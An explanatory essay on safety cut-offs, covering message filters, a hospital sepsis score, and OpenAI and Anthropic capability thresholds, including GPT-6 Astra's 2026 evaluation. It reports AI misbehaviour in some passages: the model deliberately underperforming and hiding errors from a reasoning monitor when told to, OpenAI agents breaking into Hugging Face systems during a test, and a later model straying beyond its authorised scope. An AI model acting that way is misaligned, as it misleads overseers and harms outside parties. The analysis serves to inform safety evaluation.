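If K is 99, the insurer should block any message with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If 1 in 10,000 messages is harmful, K must be above about 105 for blocking everything the filter flags to be better than having no filter.

A different cut-off might be better still. Suppose a higher one catches only 80% of harmful messages but wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless ones. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the lower cut-off stops 15 more harmful messages per million but also blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, which is 600 for each extra harmful message stopped. So if K is 300, the lower cut-off is better than no filter but worse than the higher cut-off. At a base rate of 1 in 100, the lower cut-off blocks only about six more harmless messages for each extra harmful one it stops, so it is much better than the higher one.

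GPT-6 Astra is a real example of this trade-off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the model with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. If 1 biology request in 10,000 were harmful, the newer system would stop about 17 more harmful requests per million and refuse about 37,000 more harmless ones. Refusing roughly 2,200 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped might be justified to prevent help with a biological weapon, but it would be absurd for a filter against rude language. The test requests aren't a sample of what people ask, so the real ratio could be quite different.

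A system can also check a flagged message again before blocking it. For GPT-6 Astra, a fast classifier passes suspicious content to a slower model, which decides whether to block it. If both stages had the error rates of the insurer's filter, and their errors were independent, they would catch 90 of the 100 harmful messages in the last row and wrongly block 100 harmless ones, so 47% of blocks would be right. But if one stage flags a harmless message, such as a novelist's question about poison, the other is more likely to flag it too. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to make such shared errors less common.

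### When the messages change

The error rates can change as well as the base rate, because each is an average over different kinds of message. Suppose 5% of the harmless messages in the filter's test concerned computer security, and the filter wrongly flagged 10.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest, for an average of 1%. At a security company where half of the harmless messages concern computer security, the same filter would wrongly flag 5.5% of all harmless messages. At a base rate of 1 in 100, only 15% of its flags would then be right, instead of 49%.

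Harmful messages change too, partly because people whose messages the filter blocks will try other wordings. If the catch rate at the security company falls from 95% to 60%, only 10% of flags are right, and the filter misses eight times as many harmful messages as before. Anyone who updated only the base rate in the formula would overlook both changes.

Error rates from tests built around unusually hard messages, such as OpenAI's, also don't belong in the formula, because the mix of messages in those tests differs from ordinary traffic.

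### A warning score for sepsis

Hospitals have used automated cut-offs for years. Epic, a medical records software company, built a model into its product that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, and the model can alert staff when a patient's score passes a cut-off. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

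*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The results, which *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* also cites, were worse than earlier reports had suggested. The AUC was 0.63, so a random patient with sepsis had a higher score than a random patient without it only 63% of the time. At the cut-off studied, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

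A correct alert is useful only if it changes what someone does. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the total, whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. An alert about a patient already getting treatment raises the share of cases caught but probably doesn't help the patient much.

The Michigan result doesn't describe every hospital either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of the model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per score or per patient. The model scores the same patient repeatedly, but many studies judge it once per patient. If it wrongly flagged 2% of hourly scores for patients without sepsis, and these errors were independent, 38% of those patients would trigger at least one false alert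 in a day. Successive scores for one patient are usually similar, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 2%.

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that each hospital trains this version on local data, using a newer definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a large improvement, but the model still produced many alerts and most were wrong, partly because most patients don't have sepsis. The study advises hospitals to validate the model locally and find ways to silence alerts.

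### Capability levels

AI developers also set cut-offs for whole models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

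Two of Anthropic's levels, CB-1 and CB-2, cover chemical and biological weapons, and another is a sustained twofold acceleration of AI research. The table compares some of the two companies' levels.

| Level | What the model can do | What evaluators can measure | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Answers to laboratory questions, compared with those of experts | Whether good answers would help a novice in a real laboratory |
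| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of catastrophic weapon | Test answers and results of trials with people | How much help is "significant" |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new one without people | Predictions about proteins and viruses | Whether these predictions need the same skills as designing a threat |
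| Anthropic CB-2 | Significantly help capable groups with new weapons that could far exceed past catastrophes | Performance on difficult design and planning tasks | Whether success would carry over to a weapon |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Working attacks on test targets | What counts as "many" and "hardened" |
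| Anthropic, AI research | Sustain a doubling of the pace of AI progress | How fast models improve | How much of the speed-up AI caused |

Similar levels are worded differently, and the differences could matter. A model that could by itself run laboratory equipment and produce a known, regulated pathogen would be Critical for OpenAI, but wouldn't necessarily meet CB-2, which concerns new weapons. OpenAI measures help to novices relative to the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the other tools available in the model's own year, a series of small steps could add up to a great deal of help without any step looking meaningful.

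OpenAI's Critical level for AI research requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A sustained threefold speed-up would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one.

Whether the pace of progress has doubled can depend on the scale, as with the apparent acceleration of 2024. A rule about doubling therefore has to specify the scale and the period for comparison, and someone then has to work out whether AI caused the change. A factor of two is at least easier to dispute with evidence than Anthropic's March 2025 description of its higher AI research level, "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

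### From test scores to a level

OpenAI gives many of its automated tests an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand that suggests a model may have reached a certain capability level. Passing the threshold doesn't automatically settle the level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the scores with other evidence, can ask for expert investigations, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

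GPT-6 Astra refuses some of the questions in the four tests for High capability in biology, so OpenAI also gives a score that counts every refusal as a success.

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
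| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the thresholds are estimates of how well an expert at the 80th percentile would do, based on 36, 19 and 12 experts. The threshold for the hands-on test is instead the score from always choosing the experts' most common answer. On the virology test, using the average expert would have set the threshold at 22% instead of 31%.

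Whether the model scores above the 80% threshold on the hands-on test depends on how refusals are counted. The model got 38 of 60 questions right and refused 16. Counting the refusals as correct gives 90%, but assumes that the model knew every answer it withheld. Leaving them out avoids that assumption and still gives 38 of 44, or 86%. The model falls below the threshold, at 63%, only if refusals count as wrong answers, which makes little sense when the question is what someone could learn from the model if the refusals failed.

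OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and says that studies in real laboratories might change this conclusion. A precautionary label mainly describes the evidence. The developer hasn't shown that the model could help a novice build a weapon, but can't rule this out confidently enough to omit the safeguards. Anthropic similarly released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them.

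This follows the same logic as the filter. If a missed danger is 999 times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard, a developer should act on any probability above 0.1%. But "cannot rule out" could describe a 2% chance or a 60% chance, so a reader can't tell whether two companies that use the phrase are equally cautious. A model could also enter this category without becoming more capable, for example if a test that used to give reassurance turns out to be faulty.

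Showing that a model hasn't reached a level is harder than showing that it has, since a model can fail because of a weak harness or because it wasn't trying. OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound for this reason. When its researchers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. A drop of that size on the test of unpublished procedures would take the model from 48% to below the threshold. The experiment doesn't show that the model underperforms without being told to, but it makes low scores less reassuring, as does a model's ability to recognise tests.

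### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for a model it had not yet released. On that basis, it paused internal work that used the model without meeting stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools.

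On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. One reason was the uncertainty about Astra. OpenAI also wanted to secure its research systems after other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

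On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that, based on further tests, the model met the Critical level. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release.

Several kinds of test provided evidence for the final verdict. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of these flaws from training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. GPT-6 Astra did much better on this second test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during it.

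OpenAI's experts then had the model attack a browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas. It broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. After another 12 hours, it had adapted the attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

These are strong results, but the definition requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", or new strategies carried out end to end against hardened targets. The security firm Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges with real software and hardware. The model solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone who reads "many" and "hardened" strictly could reasonably say OpenAI hadn't proved its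 case. The Critical label is easier to defend as a decision, because wrongly calling the model High could have done more harm than wrongly calling it Critical.

The next decision, that the safeguards were good enough for release, is harder for outsiders to judge. The 2025 framework said that OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but left that standard to be defined later. When the framework came out, one critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that even for High capability it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI published a summary of its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra and kept the full report internal. Readers can compare the model's test results with the definition of Critical, but they have no similar standard for judging the safeguards.

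Capability levels also leave out some reasons for holding a model back. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a fault in the model's behaviour, and a less capable model could have it too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

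### Which version a claim describes

A company can call a model capable of dangerous cyberattacks and release it two days later because the label and the release apply to different systems. The Critical label describes what the model can do with the right tools and access. Customers get a version that refuses many of the same requests and has filters and monitors around it. Security workers whom OpenAI has vetted can get fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

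| Claim about GPT-6 Astra | What OpenAI tested |
|---|---|
| It meets the Critical level in cybersecurity | The model's capability with suitable tools and access |
| It beats GPT-5.6 Sol on recent browser flaws | The model with Daybreak Blue access |
| It completes 2.4% of tasks that ask for a demonstration attack | The model with standard access |
| It completes 92% of those tasks | The model with Daybreak Blue access |
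| It is below the Critical level in biology | The model, with results from a version trained to refuse less on several tests |

The figures of 2.4% and 92% come from the same tasks, so the difference shows how much the restrictions lower the completion rate. The figures are weak evidence of which model is more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates only High in cybersecurity, completes 5% with standard access and 90% with Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue also has limits. With it, GPT-6 Astra fully completes only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

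A low completion rate with standard access is good evidence about what ordinary users can do with the model. It is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, who may find a wording that gets past the refusals, and no evidence about someone who steals the model and retrains it. The capability test should therefore use few restrictions, and the test of the safeguards should use all of them. A developer that tested only the restricted version could mistake the effect of the safeguards for a lack of capability and conclude that the model needed no safeguards.

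This distinction also affects how to read OpenAI's policy change in April 2025. The original 2023 framework ruled out releasing any model rated above "medium risk" after its safeguards were in place, while the new levels describe capability before safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions. A model that was dangerous without its safeguards but safe with them could have been rated medium under the old rule and High under the new one, and OpenAI could have released it under both. The change may still have loosened the policy, but the labels alone don't show by how much.

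### Grades that depend on other systems

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades the safety of chat systems with its AILuminate benchmark. *AILuminate* (Ghosh et al., 2025) introduced the first full version. The benchmark gives a system thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and hate, and judge models identify the answers that break its rules. A system's grade depends partly on how its rate of such answers compares with the rate of a reference system, which MLCommons derived from openly available models.

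| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate |

Suppose the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of answers and a chat system does so in 2.4%. The ratio is 1.2, so the chat system is graded Good. MLCommons then replaces the reference with a newer system that breaks the rules in 0.6% of answers. The ratio becomes 4 and the grade falls to Poor, although the chat system gives the same answers. Its customers are as safe as before, but they could now find a safer product more easily.

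Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed limit, and combining it with relative limits can make a grade impossible to get. If the reference rate fell to 0.2%, the limit for Very good would be half of that, 0.1%. Any system below 0.1% would already be Excellent, so none could be graded Very good.

A relative grade helps a buyer compare a system with the alternatives, but a hospital or school that can tolerate only a certain number of harmful answers needs to know the rate. If MLCommons keeps the old reference system, the grades stay comparable over time, but "Good" comes to mean "about as safe as open models were in 2024", which may be a low standard. Publishing the rate, the benchmark version and the reference system with the grade would let readers make either comparison.

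OpenAI's framework also depends partly on what other developers do. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI argues that its safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can use another developer's model. But if every company had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above the level of the last company that lowered its own, and the public would end up with much less protection than any of them had planned.

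### Fixed and revisable cut-offs

The main argument for a fixed cut-off is that people commit to it before they know what they will have to give up. A company that has spent heavily on a model has strong reasons to decide that a test was too strict, especially when a rival is about to release a similar one. If the cut-off is public and fixed, employees, customers and governments can see when the company has crossed it. They can also plan, because they know in advance what a given result will lead to.

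Roughly speaking, the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one but Anthropic had put the required ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced these rules in February. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans, relies on a published roadmap for safety work and regular risk reports, and provides for outside review. According to Semafor, Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, in cases where it has no significant lead over its competitors.

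Under version 3.0, the consequences of crossing a capability level are less direct than before. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, predicts that some people will be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". It points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. That is true, but a commitment that a company can revise still has some force if revising it is embarrassing.

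GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. It describes the new reports as valuable but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic has kept revising the policy since, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

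Developers can also have good reasons to revise a cut-off. If OpenAI had kept ExploitBench as the main test after GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, it could not have measured how much further the model could go. A fixed cut-off can also become too lax, because a biology score that was acceptable for a chatbot may not be acceptable once a company connects the model to laboratory equipment. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment after significant changes in how people can use a model.

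A justified revision to a safety test can look the same as a convenient one. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for High capability in biology because models may have reached the top of their useful range. GPT-6 Astra is above the threshold on both when OpenAI counts refusals as successes. Without those two tests, the model would be above the threshold on one test out of two instead of three out of four, with no change in its knowledge. OpenAI also replaced two tests for the Critical level in biology, one of which had a variable name that gave away part of the answer. That change didn't affect the verdict, because the model was far below the old thresholds too. We know this only because OpenAI reported results from the old tests one last time.

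That practice removes much of the conflict between the two approaches. A developer can revise its tests when it has better evidence, as long as it announces the new cut-off before testing the next model and publishes that model's results under both the old and new rules. It could also apply stricter cut-offs immediately but require a delay and an outside review before loosening one. This would sometimes keep an unnecessary safeguard in place for a few months, which is usually less harmful than finding out after release that the old cut-off was right.
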